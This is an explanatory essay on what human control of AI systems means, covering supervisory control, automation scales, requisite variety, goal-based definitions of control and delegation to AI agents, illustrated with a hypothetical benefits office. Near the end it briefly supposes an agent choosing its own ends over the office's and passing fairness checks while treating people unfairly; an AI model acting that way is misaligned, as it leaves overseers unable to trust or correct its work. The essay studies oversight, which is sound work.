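# What counts as human control of AI systems, from direct operation to supervision

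## Operating a system and supervising one

Human control of AI systems is the problem of how people direct, check, correct and stop machines that make decisions or act with some independence. Engineers faced this problem before modern AI, in autopilots, power stations and undersea robots. Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats took it up later, when software began to sort benefit claims and help select military targets. Hardly anyone disputes that a driver who turns the wheel controls where the car goes, but people disagree about whether someone is in control when they start a machine, check some of what it does and keep a way of stopping it.

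An operator decides each action of a process as it happens. A supervisor sets goals or limits for a process that runs by itself, watches it and can step in. Either may have control, if control means being able to set an attainable goal for a process and reliably bring it about. The goal has to be attainable because an owner can still be in control of a boiler that cannot heat the house to 60 degrees. Success has to be reliable because the house could reach the chosen temperature once by luck.

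### The control loop

Suppose a woman controls her home's heating by hand. The thermometer reads 17 degrees and she wants 20, so she opens the boiler valve, waits and checks again. At 21 she closes it a little. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening a control loop, because each adjustment affects the next reading. Without the thermometer she could still turn the valve, but the loop would be open because she wouldn't learn what effect each adjustment had.

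A thermostat takes over the cycle. Its sensor measures the temperature, and its switch turns the boiler on below, say, 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, even while everyone is asleep. The householder still has a choice to make, but she now picks a temperature (the "set point") instead of a valve position. Every so often she notices that the room feels cold and turns the dial, which forms a second, slower loop around the thermostat's.

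The new arrangement can also fail in a new way. If the installer put the thermostat above a radiator, it will switch the boiler off while the bedrooms are still at 15°C. The inner loop is working as designed, so only someone in the outer loop, who knows what the heating is for, can notice the problem.

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of his career on that outer loop, under the name of supervisory control. The idea grew out of work on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person steers from a distance. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* recounts that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly a delayed signal disrupts the steering. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to travel to the moon and back. An operator on Earth steering an arm on the moon therefore sees an out-of-date picture,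 so she has to move the arm a little, stop, and wait.

Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell described a way around this in 1967. The person sends a task, rather than individual movements, to a computer at the far end, which senses the results of its actions and corrects them there. Told to take a nut off a bolt, the computer could turn the nut, pull, measure the resistance and turn again until the nut came free. The delay then limits only how often the person can assign tasks. The method has advantages even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when it is about to drop something or hit a wall.

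In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term "supervisory control" to the similarity between supervising staff and supervising automatic equipment. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for her. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager has to be involved.

Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict definition and a loose one. Under the strict definition, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop, using sensors to monitor the task and motors or valves to act on it. Under the loose definition, the computer may only condense data for a display, or expand a short command into detailed actions with no immediate feedback. The difference is large because under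 the strict definition the computer responds to new information on "only blanket authorization" from the supervisor. But the supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of system she is using, since everything she sees and does passes through the computer.

The supervisor's own work, on this account, has five parts:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do and when to shut it down.
2. Instructing: turning the plan into a program or settings.
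3. Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency or to make a repair.
5. Learning: drawing on experience to plan better.

These five functions run at different speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost continuously while monitoring, returns to instructing after an intervention, and changes the plan through learning only at long intervals. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The person does not always perform all of these functions. In the nuclear plants of the 1980s, electronics triggered the main emergency response to extreme faults, and the human supervisor dealt with what followed and with milder failures. Sheridan and Hennessy count even a lift attendant who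 presses "door open" as a passenger approaches as a supervisor. She supervises a very simple machine by overriding it, that is, by stopping or changing what it would otherwise do.

Aviation was an early example of the shift from operating to supervising. Sheridan (1983) wrote in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* that pilots were turning from continuous "in-the-loop" controllers into flight managers. In one experiment he summarises, his student Dana Yoerger had people fly a simulated transport aircraft along a path. They flew better, and found the task less demanding, when they could set a heading or a rate of climb directly than when they had to control the aircraft's attitude. When the automatic modes failed and the subjects had to recover in a less automatic one, heading control proved unsuitable because they could not work out a new heading from the display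 and enter it quickly enough. Heading control therefore worked well in routine flight but badly in a failure, which suggests that a supervisor's control has to be judged separately for the two.

Supervised systems are usually more complex than a thermostat, too complex for one person to follow all at once, and one supervisor may have many automatic subsystems under her. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the computer to select the information relevant to each decision, present it clearly, alert the supervisor when something needed attention, and suggest what to do. This help is sensible, but it makes her depend on the system she supervises for her view of the process.

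It is disputed whether the model still fits current AI. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, doubt that it suits systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. People instruct these systems in ordinary language, repeatedly while the system is running and in endlessly varied ways, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed division of tasks between person and machine. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo prefer to think of control as something that people and AI systems produce together. The point about instructions is a good one, but someone who gives an AI system a task in a paragraph and comes back an hour later to check the result is still supervising it in a way Sheridan would have recognised.

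### Scales of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten steps between a person who does everything and a computer that does. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant it to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce the steps, which run as follows in shortened form:

| Step | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
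|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the finished job | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Also suggests one option | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approving |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice in good time | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports afterwards | Reading the report |
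| 8 | Does the whole job and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | Reading what it reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report | Nothing assured |

The important break for questions of control is between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, nothing happens if the person does nothing, but from step 6 onwards the action goes ahead unless she stops it. From step 7, she hears of it only afterwards, if at all.

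A single number on a scale describes many systems poorly. A navigation app, for example, gathers traffic data and works out routes on its own, but it offers the driver three routes to choose from and leaves the driving to her. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this problem by splitting the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level of automation. The app then scores high on the first two, somewhere in the middle on the third, and low on the fourth. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes people's work rather than simply taking over some of it.

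The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report to the US Department of Defense, reviewed many of the studies of "levels of autonomy" that the department had funded and found them "not particularly helpful" to design. The board argued that the levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how it works with its operator, which matters more. One system can also be at several levels at once, because some functions need a person while others run unattended, but the levels suggest that a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission. The board advised the department to abandon the levels and specify which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, allowing for changes across mission phases and command ranks. The four-function model meets part of this objection because it lets one system have several levels. But those levels still describe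 the machine's share of the work and don't show how well the person and the machine work together.

Others have asked whether the levels predict anything. Tsamados and colleagues list critics who found too little empirical support for them, doubted that a person and a machine can simply swap roles, or objected that the scale leaves out moral responsibility. The human-factors researcher David Kaber is among these critics, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of his assessment of the evidence. They write that models of this type may not describe what operators actually do in complex systems, and that research should move beyond artificial laboratory tasks. This is a strong objection to choosing a level for its expected effect on people, but a much weaker one to using the levels as a vocabulary.

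More recently, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the scales assume a single loop which people are either inside or outside. They add that the scales focus on deciding and acting, while many failures in practice come from misunderstanding the situation. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, for example, has fired on friendly aircraft. Tsamados and colleagues cite an investigation after which the Army admitted that its operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. Being able to stop a missile is of little use to a crew that does not know what it is aimed at. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in the 1980s, when she observed that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job and less practice at it.

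Tsamados and colleagues report that Sheridan later called the scale a rudimentary idea and said he had meant it as a way of thinking about machine behaviour and human roles, never as a guideline. Taken that way, the scale holds up against most of the criticism. It records who must act, and when, for a machine's action to go ahead, but not whether the person can bring about what she wants.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

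Policy documents mostly use fewer terms. The best-known set in Europe comes from an expert group that the European Commission convened to write ethical guidelines for AI. The group published a draft in December 2018 and delivered its revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page lists three approaches that can secure proper oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

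The group used "in the loop" to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it thought was often neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" meant that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. "In command", the broadest of the three, meant that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

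In everyday use, the first two labels have narrowed. Each decision requires a person in the loop to act, while a person on the loop watches and may intervene. This differs from Sheridan's usage, in which pilots were in the loop because they had their hands on the controls. An official who approves a computer's recommendation counts as in the loop today, although on Sheridan's account she would be closer to a supervisor. The group's own wording is also looser than everyday usage. Under it, someone who has a day to cancel each decision counts as in the loop because she "can intervene in every decision cycle", even though no decision requires her to act.

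### A benefits office with five arrangements

In a hypothetical example, a public office receives 10,000 benefit claims each month, about 460 per working day, and either pays or refuses each one. The office has an AI system that can read the forms and supporting documents, and could organise the work in any of five ways.

| Arrangement | How a claim becomes a decision | Nearest step on the 1978 scale | Usual label |
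|---|---|---|---|
| A | A caseworker decides each claim | 1 | None needed: she is the operator |
| B | The AI recommends, and a caseworker must approve | 5 | In the loop |
| C | The AI's decision takes effect after 24 hours unless a caseworker vetoes it | 6 | On the loop |
| D | The AI decides; staff review past decisions weekly and adjust the system | 7 | On the loop, loosely |
| E | The AI decides under rules that managers set in advance and do not watch in use | 8 or higher | In command, perhaps |

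The staff are less involved in individual claims with each row. In B, a claim waits until the caseworker deals with it. In C, about 460 decisions take effect on an ordinary working day whether or not anyone has looked at them. In D, some 2,300 decisions go out between staff reviews. At a review, the staff can change how the system treats next week's claims, but a claimant it wrongly refused on Monday has already received her refusal letter.

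The scale and the labels give a fair first description of these cases, but they leave out a good deal. In A, if the AI sorts the documents and the caseworker reads only its one-page summary, she makes every decision, but the software does most of the work of acquiring and analysing information. The four-function model can show this division of work, unlike the 1978 scale. E's managers hear little or nothing about individual claims, which puts E near the bottom of the table of steps, but they wrote the rules that settle all 10,000, and no step on the scale accounts for writing the rules. The Defense Science Board maintained that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, and in that broad sense E has supervisors too. Because "supervision" can then describe both B and E, the term is of little use for judging how much control people have.

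Whether a system is under human control also depends on where one draws its boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as a machine and a person who checks its output, or as one system with a human in the loop, and they warn that the choice can affect how people run the line. B allows the same two descriptions. The AI may be producing recommendations that nobody in the office understands or can change, while the office as a whole still reaches the decisions it wants because caseworkers catch the bad ones. The decision process here means the whole chain of machine and people that turns a claim into a decision. Someone who says that B is under human control might mean the software or the decision process, and could be right about one and wrong about the other.

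The meanings of "control" and "oversight" shift in a similar way. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for practical measures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. In their usage, the weekly meeting in D is oversight. Oversight more commonly means monitoring a running process with the power to correct it. Staff who do that well enough might control the process after all, though not any single claim in it.

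In arrangement A, a caseworker decides whether one claimant gets her money, but it is far from obvious that anyone decides what share of the 10,000 claimants do. In arrangement E, the managers have decided how the office will treat every claimant, but they will never see an individual file. Suppose a woman with a good claim is refused under each arrangement. Who in the office could have changed the decision, and who could make sure that the next person like her is approved?

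## Why control becomes harder to specify at higher levels

In arrangement A, the caseworker who refused the woman could have approved her instead, but she can promise nothing to the next claimant, whose case a colleague may handle. In arrangement E, the managers can protect the next claimant by rewriting a rule, but the woman has already been refused. The caseworker and the managers have control at different levels. Levels differ in how general the decision is, from a single action to a rule for many actions to the purpose of the whole system. It is fairly easy to say what someone controls when she decides a single action, but it gets harder as the level rises, for reasons that have little to do with AI in particular.

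### What a general instruction leaves open

Suppose the managers in arrangement E give the AI system one instruction, to reject exactly 5% of this month's 10,000 claims. Each claim requires a yes-or-no decision, which takes one bit to specify, so specifying the whole month's decisions takes 10,000 bits. The instruction sets the number of rejections at 500 but doesn't specify which claims to reject.

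There are 10,000! / (500! × 9,500!) ways to follow the managers' one-sentence instruction to pick 500 claims out of 10,000, a number with 861 digits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 2,860, so whoever carries out the instruction still has as much choice as 2,860 free yes-or-no decisions would give. With no instruction, there would be 10,000 such decisions, one for each claim, so the managers have settled the equivalent of about 7,140 of them.

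By that count the managers have decided most of the matter, but it doesn't measure how important the remaining decision is. If 500 of the claims are ineligible, only one of those selections rejects all the ineligible claims and no others. A system that rejected 500 claims at random would follow the instruction exactly, but on average 475 of the claims it rejected would be eligible.

When a person specifies only part of a choice, something else has to make the rest of it. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) gives the example of a husband who decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who might narrow the field to two models and toss a coin. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of regulation and communication in machines, animals and societies), argued that cleverness cannot replace the missing information.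 Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so a person who has supplied only five bits has not yet picked a card.

The gap opens when an instruction specifies only a total, as the 5% rule does, or uses words that someone has to interpret, such as "sufficient proof". A general instruction doesn't always create this gap. "Reject every household with an income above €2,000 a month" mentions no particular claim, but it leaves nothing open once the office knows the incomes from its files. Most instructions to AI agents are open in one of these two ways, because they specify a result and let the agent decide how to reach it.

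### Requisite variety

The supervisor could try to close the gap by intervening case by case. How much she can achieve that way depends on how many different responses she has. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on how much will remain outside her control. "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities in a set.

He introduced it as a game. One player, D for disturbance, picks a row of a table of letters. The other, R for regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

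| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome *a*, she can get it every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. She can force *b* or *c* just as reliably. Without column γ she loses that power, because rows 1 and 2 can still give *a* but row 3 contains only *b* and *c*.

The law holds for tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In other words, if R always made the same move, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. In such a table with *r* rows and *c* columns, R cannot get the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. The proof is short. R has to choose one cell in each row. Any one outcome stands at most once in each column, so it can fill at most *c* of her chosen cells, and filling all *r* takes at least *r*/*c* outcomes. With the varieties in logarithms, the law becomes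 a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Because this is a fact about tables, no new invention can overturn it.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of benefit case, with entitlements of €1, €2 and so on up to €1,000. A payment machine has four settings, each paying one fixed sum, and a supervisor looks at each file and picks a setting. She cares about the error, the difference between the payment and the entitlement. Under any one setting, the 1,000 kinds of case give 1,000 different errors, so the condition holds and she is left with at least 1,000/4 = 250 distinct errors. Settings of €125, €375, €625 and €875 reach that minimum. However carefully she works, at most four kinds of case get exactly the right amount.

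This limit often doesn't apply to real systems because they don't meet its condition. If the machine reads the file and works out the entitlement itself, a single setting can give zero error for all 1,000 kinds of case. Ashby allowed for this by adding a term, *k*, for the maximum number of times an outcome can appear in a column, which lowers the minimum to *r*/(*kc*). *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of the principle, calls this term buffering. A tortoise's shell is a buffer because it reduces many different blows to the same negligible effect without the tortoise having to respond. The machine's calculations are a buffer for the supervisor because they handle the differences between cases without the supervisor having to change the setting.

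Her control now depends on what the designers built the machine to do. It handles the variety of cases that she could not, but it might do so for a goal other than correct payments. A machine that keeps the office's total spending or the time per file steady may also cope smoothly with all 1,000 kinds of case, without preventing payment errors. Four settings are plenty if the designers built the machine to pay people their entitlement, but nearly useless if they built it to clear files. Ashby described the favourable case, in which a controller chooses the target and a perfect regulator achieves it whatever the disturbances. The controller then has complete control of the outcome, provided the regulator must obey.

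Where the condition holds, a small amount of supervision can produce a large amount of regulation. In one of Ashby's examples, a water bath needs a one-bit correction, warmer or cooler, 100 times a day, or 36,500 bits a year. If specifying a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, its owner gets about 36 times as much regulation in a year as she put in. In another example, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it by maintaining 2,000 air conditioners. Most of the information that regulates the rooms then passes from the air to the machines without going through the men.

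These examples fit poorly with Ashby's best-known illustration of the law, that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That may be right for what one man could regulate by his own responses, but it leaves out the officials who handled the details as he wanted, much as the air conditioners do for the twenty men.

If the machine can't absorb enough of the disturbances, a supervisor can accept a lower standard or acquire more responses. She may also discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. If only 40 of the 1,000 kinds of case ever occur, the minimum drops from 250 errors to ten. Otherwise, she has to choose what to neglect. Ashby thought that economists and psychotherapists were usually in this position, because their capacity was fixed and using it on some problems left less for others.

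### Late and coarse feedback

The caseworker in arrangement A reads each file, whereas the staff in arrangement D read a weekly report on some 2,300 decisions. People at higher levels typically see less detail about more decisions. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (2018) sets out a three-level design for decision-making in which the strategic level gives a planner its goals and checks its plans, using knowledge that is generally coarser but covers more space and time. This wider view makes it possible to find patterns across 10,000 claims, but it hides small faults.

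If the AI system rejects 5% of claims, an average week brings about 115 rejections, and chance alone will commonly move that figure up or down by ten. Suppose a software update causes the system to misread some documents and reject ten eligible people a week. A weekly total of 125 would look normal. Someone who watched only the total would need about ten weeks of figures before the average was clearly above 115 (by three standard errors), and by then 100 people would have gone without their money. If the update also made the system approve ten ineligible claims a week, the total wouldn't change.

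The delay also arises because staff work from reports of past decisions, so some claimants have to lose out before anyone can find the fault. A thermostat has the same limitation, since it responds to an open door only once the room has begun to cool. Ashby called this regulation by error. A mouse that runs when it sees the cat, by contrast, responds to the disturbance before it does any harm.

Better reports help only if the supervisor knows how to respond to them. In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem, which they summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved a weaker claim, that among the regulators that keep outcomes as steady as possible, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Its responses therefore form a kind of map of the system's states, though several states may share a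 response. Such a map can be just a list of what to do in each state, which a regulator can follow without understanding why it works.

Even so, the list has to distinguish any two states that need different responses. For example, rejections may rise because fraudsters have found a loophole or because a scanner has started to misread forms. The supervisor should tighten the rules in the first case and repair the scanner in the second, but she can't tell from the weekly total which has happened.

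She may also know exactly what is wrong and lack the means to change it. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman made this problem precise by calling a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Suppose the office has 300 housing claims and 200 disability claims waiting, and the supervisor's only lever is overtime, which shortens both queues by the same number each week. She can bring them down to 200 and 100, or to 100 and zero, but she cannot change the gap of 100 between them.

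Kalman's test detects such gaps from the equations. It applies to systems that follow the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where x lists the system's *n* variables, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe how the system changes by itself and how the input affects it. Such a system is controllable if the matrices B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B together have *n* independent columns. In the example, A leaves both queues unchanged and B removes one claim from each, so B and AB are the same column, but the test requires two independent columns. A second lever that moved staff from one queue to the other would add the second independent column.

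Kalman's companion idea, observability, is whether someone can work out the state of a system from its outputs. If the supervisor's report gives only the total of 500 claims waiting, she can't see the gap that she is also unable to close. Both tests concern what is possible in principle, when the equations are known and nothing interferes. A supervisor may therefore lack control in practice even when the system passes the controllability test, though failing it does show that she lacks full control of a system like this one.

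### Setting and getting goals

Each of these limits affects whether someone can bring about what she wants, and Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) base their account of control on that question in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They observe that people who warn about losing control of AI seldom say what control is. They define it as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them, or "set and get goals" for short, which is the definition applied earlier to the boiler's owner. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. It can't be a foregone conclusion, so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise when it happens.

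The account separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. An entity may be a person, a company or something as loose as the community of mathematicians, and its system may contain other people with goals of their own. To be in control, an entity needs four things:

1. It can set goals and change them. A tourist stuck in traffic can save her holiday by booking a later flight.
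2. Its system has a working control loop.
3. The system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity for the disturbances it meets. The capacity has to be available in use: a heater that could cope with a blizzard won't do so if its owner has capped its power to save fuel.
4. The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the entity's own. A delivery company needn't care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, but it does care whether he wants to steal the parcels.

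Capacity and alignment often conflict. A caseworker with wide discretion can help a family whose situation the rules don't cover, but her managers will be less able to predict what she will do. Strict rules would make her more predictable, but she couldn't help that family.

In their account of the control loop, Chin and colleagues use Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, and they add that a good decision accounts for future effects. The theorem is too weak to support that much, but the claim is plausible without it, for the reason illustrated by the faulty scanner.

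The most useful part of the account is that it defines control separately for each goal. On this view, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. An entity may have a system that reliably achieves one goal but none that achieves another, even when the second is part of the first. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep.

Chin and colleagues base their levels on management theory. In 1964, Robert Anthony divided planning and control in organisations into strategic planning, management control and technical control, which later writers turned into strategic, tactical and operational decisions. Strategic decisions are abstract and long-term, and people may not find out for years that one was wrong. Tactical decisions make a strategy more concrete. Operational decisions carry out the tactics, usually by a set procedure,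 and are the easiest to check. Above all three, Chin and colleagues place ideals, the values that explain why people wanted the strategy.

The same decision can be at different levels for different people. Hiring one driver is an operational decision for the delivery company but may be a strategic one for the driver. One refusal in 10,000 is routine for the benefits office, but the claimant may lose her flat because of it.

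### Control at one level without another

Suppose the benefits office's strategic goal is to pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else. One of its tactical goals is to keep refusals near 5%, and its operational goal is to decide each claim correctly.

Suppose that 20 caseworkers in arrangement A each handle 500 claims a month. Ten lenient caseworkers refuse 3% of their claims and ten strict ones refuse 7%, so the office as a whole refuses 5%, which meets its target. Nobody has decided on that overall rate, although a caseworker deliberately made each refusal. If four strict caseworkers replace four lenient ones, the rate rises to 5.8%, or 80 more refusals a month, with no change in the claimants or the policy. The caseworkers have operational control, but the office lacks tactical control until somebody starts comparing their refusal rates.

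Arrangement E can also fail in the opposite way. The managers keep refusals at exactly 5% every month, and could get 4% next month by changing one number. But the AI system may be reaching 5% by refusing people with foreign birth certificates, which it reads badly. In that case, the managers meet their target but not the strategic goal.

A failure at a low level also doesn't always spread to higher levels. If a tired caseworker in arrangement B approves a wrong refusal and a quick appeal corrects it, the office loses control of one decision for a fortnight but still meets its larger goal. Chin and colleagues make the same point with the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five.

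One recent example from Chin and colleagues is Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month in 2024. It settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but the quality of service fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company resumed recruiting people. It had firm control over how long a query took but too little over whether customers got good help. Chin and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of variety. This fits, because average speed was a poor measure of the capacity to deal with rare problems.

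Their account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is less complete. Between 2013 and 2019, software flagged benefit applicants as high-risk, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues attribute this to misaligned goals, since the software presumably picked out features related to nationality and income patterns. This explanation is a guess about the software, and it leaves out the officials. A risk score becomes an accusation only when someone acts on it, so the diagnosis depends on whether one counts the officials as part of the process. It also matters whose control is in question. An agency that judged itself by the money it recovered could have thought it was in control throughout, while the families lost control of their finances.

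### Objections to a goal-based definition

Chin and colleagues' definition of control may be too broad, since it covers shepherds, companies and the whole field of mathematics. What counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the goal-setter and the context. In their formal version, an entity is in control if it only sets goals that it has the means to achieve. A manager could then gain control by lowering her goals. If she gave up on paying the right people and settled for a 5% refusal rate, she would be more in control than before, although nothing in the office had improved. Ashby listed lower standards among the ways to make regulation possible, but called that solution "somewhat trivial". The definition needs someone to fix the goal beforehand, preferably someone other than the person whose control is in question.

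Goals that nobody stated are a worse problem. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, which they admit is rather subjective. If the observer infers the office's goals this way, turning away people with foreign birth certificates becomes one of them, and the office achieves it reliably. Hardly any organisation could then lose control. Inferring goals from behaviour may be harmless when studying mathematicians, but it is no use for deciding whether an office, or a society that depends on AI, still has control.

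A person can also get what she wants from a system that she has no power to redirect. Suppose an outside firm runs the AI system and would ignore any instruction from the managers, but happens to want the same people paid as they do. The managers' goal is met every month. The requirement that an entity can change its goals rules out the claim that the managers are in control generally. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim that they control this one goal, because for that Chin and colleagues require only that a system able to achieve it is available to them. A better test is whether the result would have been different if the managers had chosen a different goal, which is close to what philosophers ask about indirect control.

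Chin and colleagues would accept some of this breadth because their purpose requires it. They want to discuss whether people can still secure food, friendship and decent services, and they say explicitly that this does not require control over AI systems. By their definition, humanity could be in control while relying on machines it could not command, as long as it kept setting and achieving its goals. Anyone who thinks the power to command or stop the machines matters even while things are going well will find the definition too weak.

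Others think it claims too much. Chin and colleagues report that Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that control over social systems is a collapsing fantasy. Their argument draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that social systems continually reproduce themselves by their own logic. An outsider can disturb such a system but can't instruct it, and can at most become attuned to how it works. Kimmel (2023) similarly argues in *Inviting systemic self-organization* that people regulate complex systems in general by skilfully "riding on" their dynamics, rather than by working against those dynamics to try to control them.

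Chin and colleagues reply that the disagreement is partly about framing. Much of what they mean by control is observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, as a delivery company already does when it offers drivers a bonus instead of steering their trucks. They also argue that without the word "control" we could no longer distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who cannot. This reply answers critics who object only to command, since people can choose a goal and steer a system towards it without commanding it.

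The sceptics doubt that the steering is reliable. That question remains open, and the answer probably varies from one system to another. When a benefits office raises its income limit, it can check next month whether the payments changed accordingly. A ministry that wants the public to trust the office can publish figures, apologise for mistakes and hope that trust follows. "Disturb" may be a fair word for what the ministry is doing.

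## Delegating decisions to an AI system

The benefits office and the ministry above it delegate most of their work, which means they give someone or something a task and some freedom in how to carry it out. When a manager delegates to an AI system, how much control she keeps depends on what she hands over besides the work.

### The parts of a delegation

Suppose an office has 300 claims that are stuck because each lacks a document. It asks an AI agent to get these documents. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as searching records and sending letters.

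| Part of the delegation | In this example |
|---|---|
| Task | Get the missing document for each of the 300 claims |
| Discretion | Choose whom to ask, in what order and in what words |
| Authority | Write in the office's name and look up tax records |
| Limits | Contact no employers, spend at most €500, finish by Friday |
| Duty to report | List each evening what has arrived and what hasn't |
| Power to take the task back | The office can cancel the agent's access at any time |

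An agent can have discretion without authority, or the reverse. In arrangement B, the AI has wide discretion over what to recommend but no authority, because a caseworker decides each claim. A program that signs and posts standard letters has authority to commit the office but no discretion. An agent with both needs the most care, since its bad choices take effect in someone else's name.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes rules for software that controls access to data, takes its idea of delegation from contract law, where one party transfers its duties to another. The analogy is imperfect because someone who delegates a contractual duty usually remains responsible for it but can hold the delegate to account, while an office can't hold an AI agent to account. If the agent sends a claimant's papers to the wrong address, she can complain to the office, but the office can't sue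 the agent. It may only be able to sue the supplier.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When the period ends, the agent loses its right to trade, but Alice still owns it.

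Outsiders also need to know about these arrangements. A tax office can't tell from a request for someone's records whether the benefits office sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a digital authorization that would let the tax office verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. Cryptography links the authorization to the identity of the person who granted it. The tax office could then confirm that the agent may see the records, but not whether tax records are a sensible place to look for a missing rental contract.

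*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that AI agents interpret vague instructions, so users who delegate a task also give the agent considerable authority over how to do it. The paper therefore examines whether agents use that authority as users expect, whereas earlier research mostly examined how much authority users transfer.

### Tasks, means and ends

If the office had told the agent to send one fixed letter to each of the 300 claimants, it would have delegated a task and almost nothing else. Telling the agent to get the documents also lets it choose the means. If the office told it to do whatever is best about the backlog, the agent might decide that quick payment matters more than complete files, and it would then be choosing ends as well.

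In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which it may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals. They also consider agents with even more autonomy, which people would have to trust with moral decisions, but add that people may never choose to permit this.

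Means and ends are harder to tell apart in practice. One test is whether someone who knew all the facts and the office's goal could work out the right choice. If so, the choice concerns means; otherwise, whoever makes it is settling part of the goal.

Suppose the office tells its AI system to decide claims accurately, and the system estimates the probability *p* that each claimant qualifies. Refusing a claimant is a mistake with probability *p*, and paying her is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should pay whenever *p* is above 1/2. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, it should pay whenever *p* is above 1/4, because 3*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*. A claimant with a 40% chance of qualifying would be refused under the first cut-off and paid under the second. The facts of her claim don't determine how bad each mistake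 is, so an office that leaves the cut-off to the system, or to the engineers who built it, has delegated a choice of ends, probably without noticing.

Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that affect how much freedom it is safe to give an agent. One is reversibility. An agent can draft an email freely because anyone can delete a draft, but it needs tighter limits before it sends the email or deletes a database. Another is how easily someone can verify the result. They propose "contract-first decomposition", under which people delegate a task only when they can verify its outcome precisely, and split vaguer tasks into smaller pieces until they can. This works for the missing documents because the office can check whether each one has arrived. Fairness is harder to verify this way, since the office could split "treat claimants fairly" into twenty checks on deadlines and wording, and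 an agent could pass them all while treating people unfairly.

### Principals and agents

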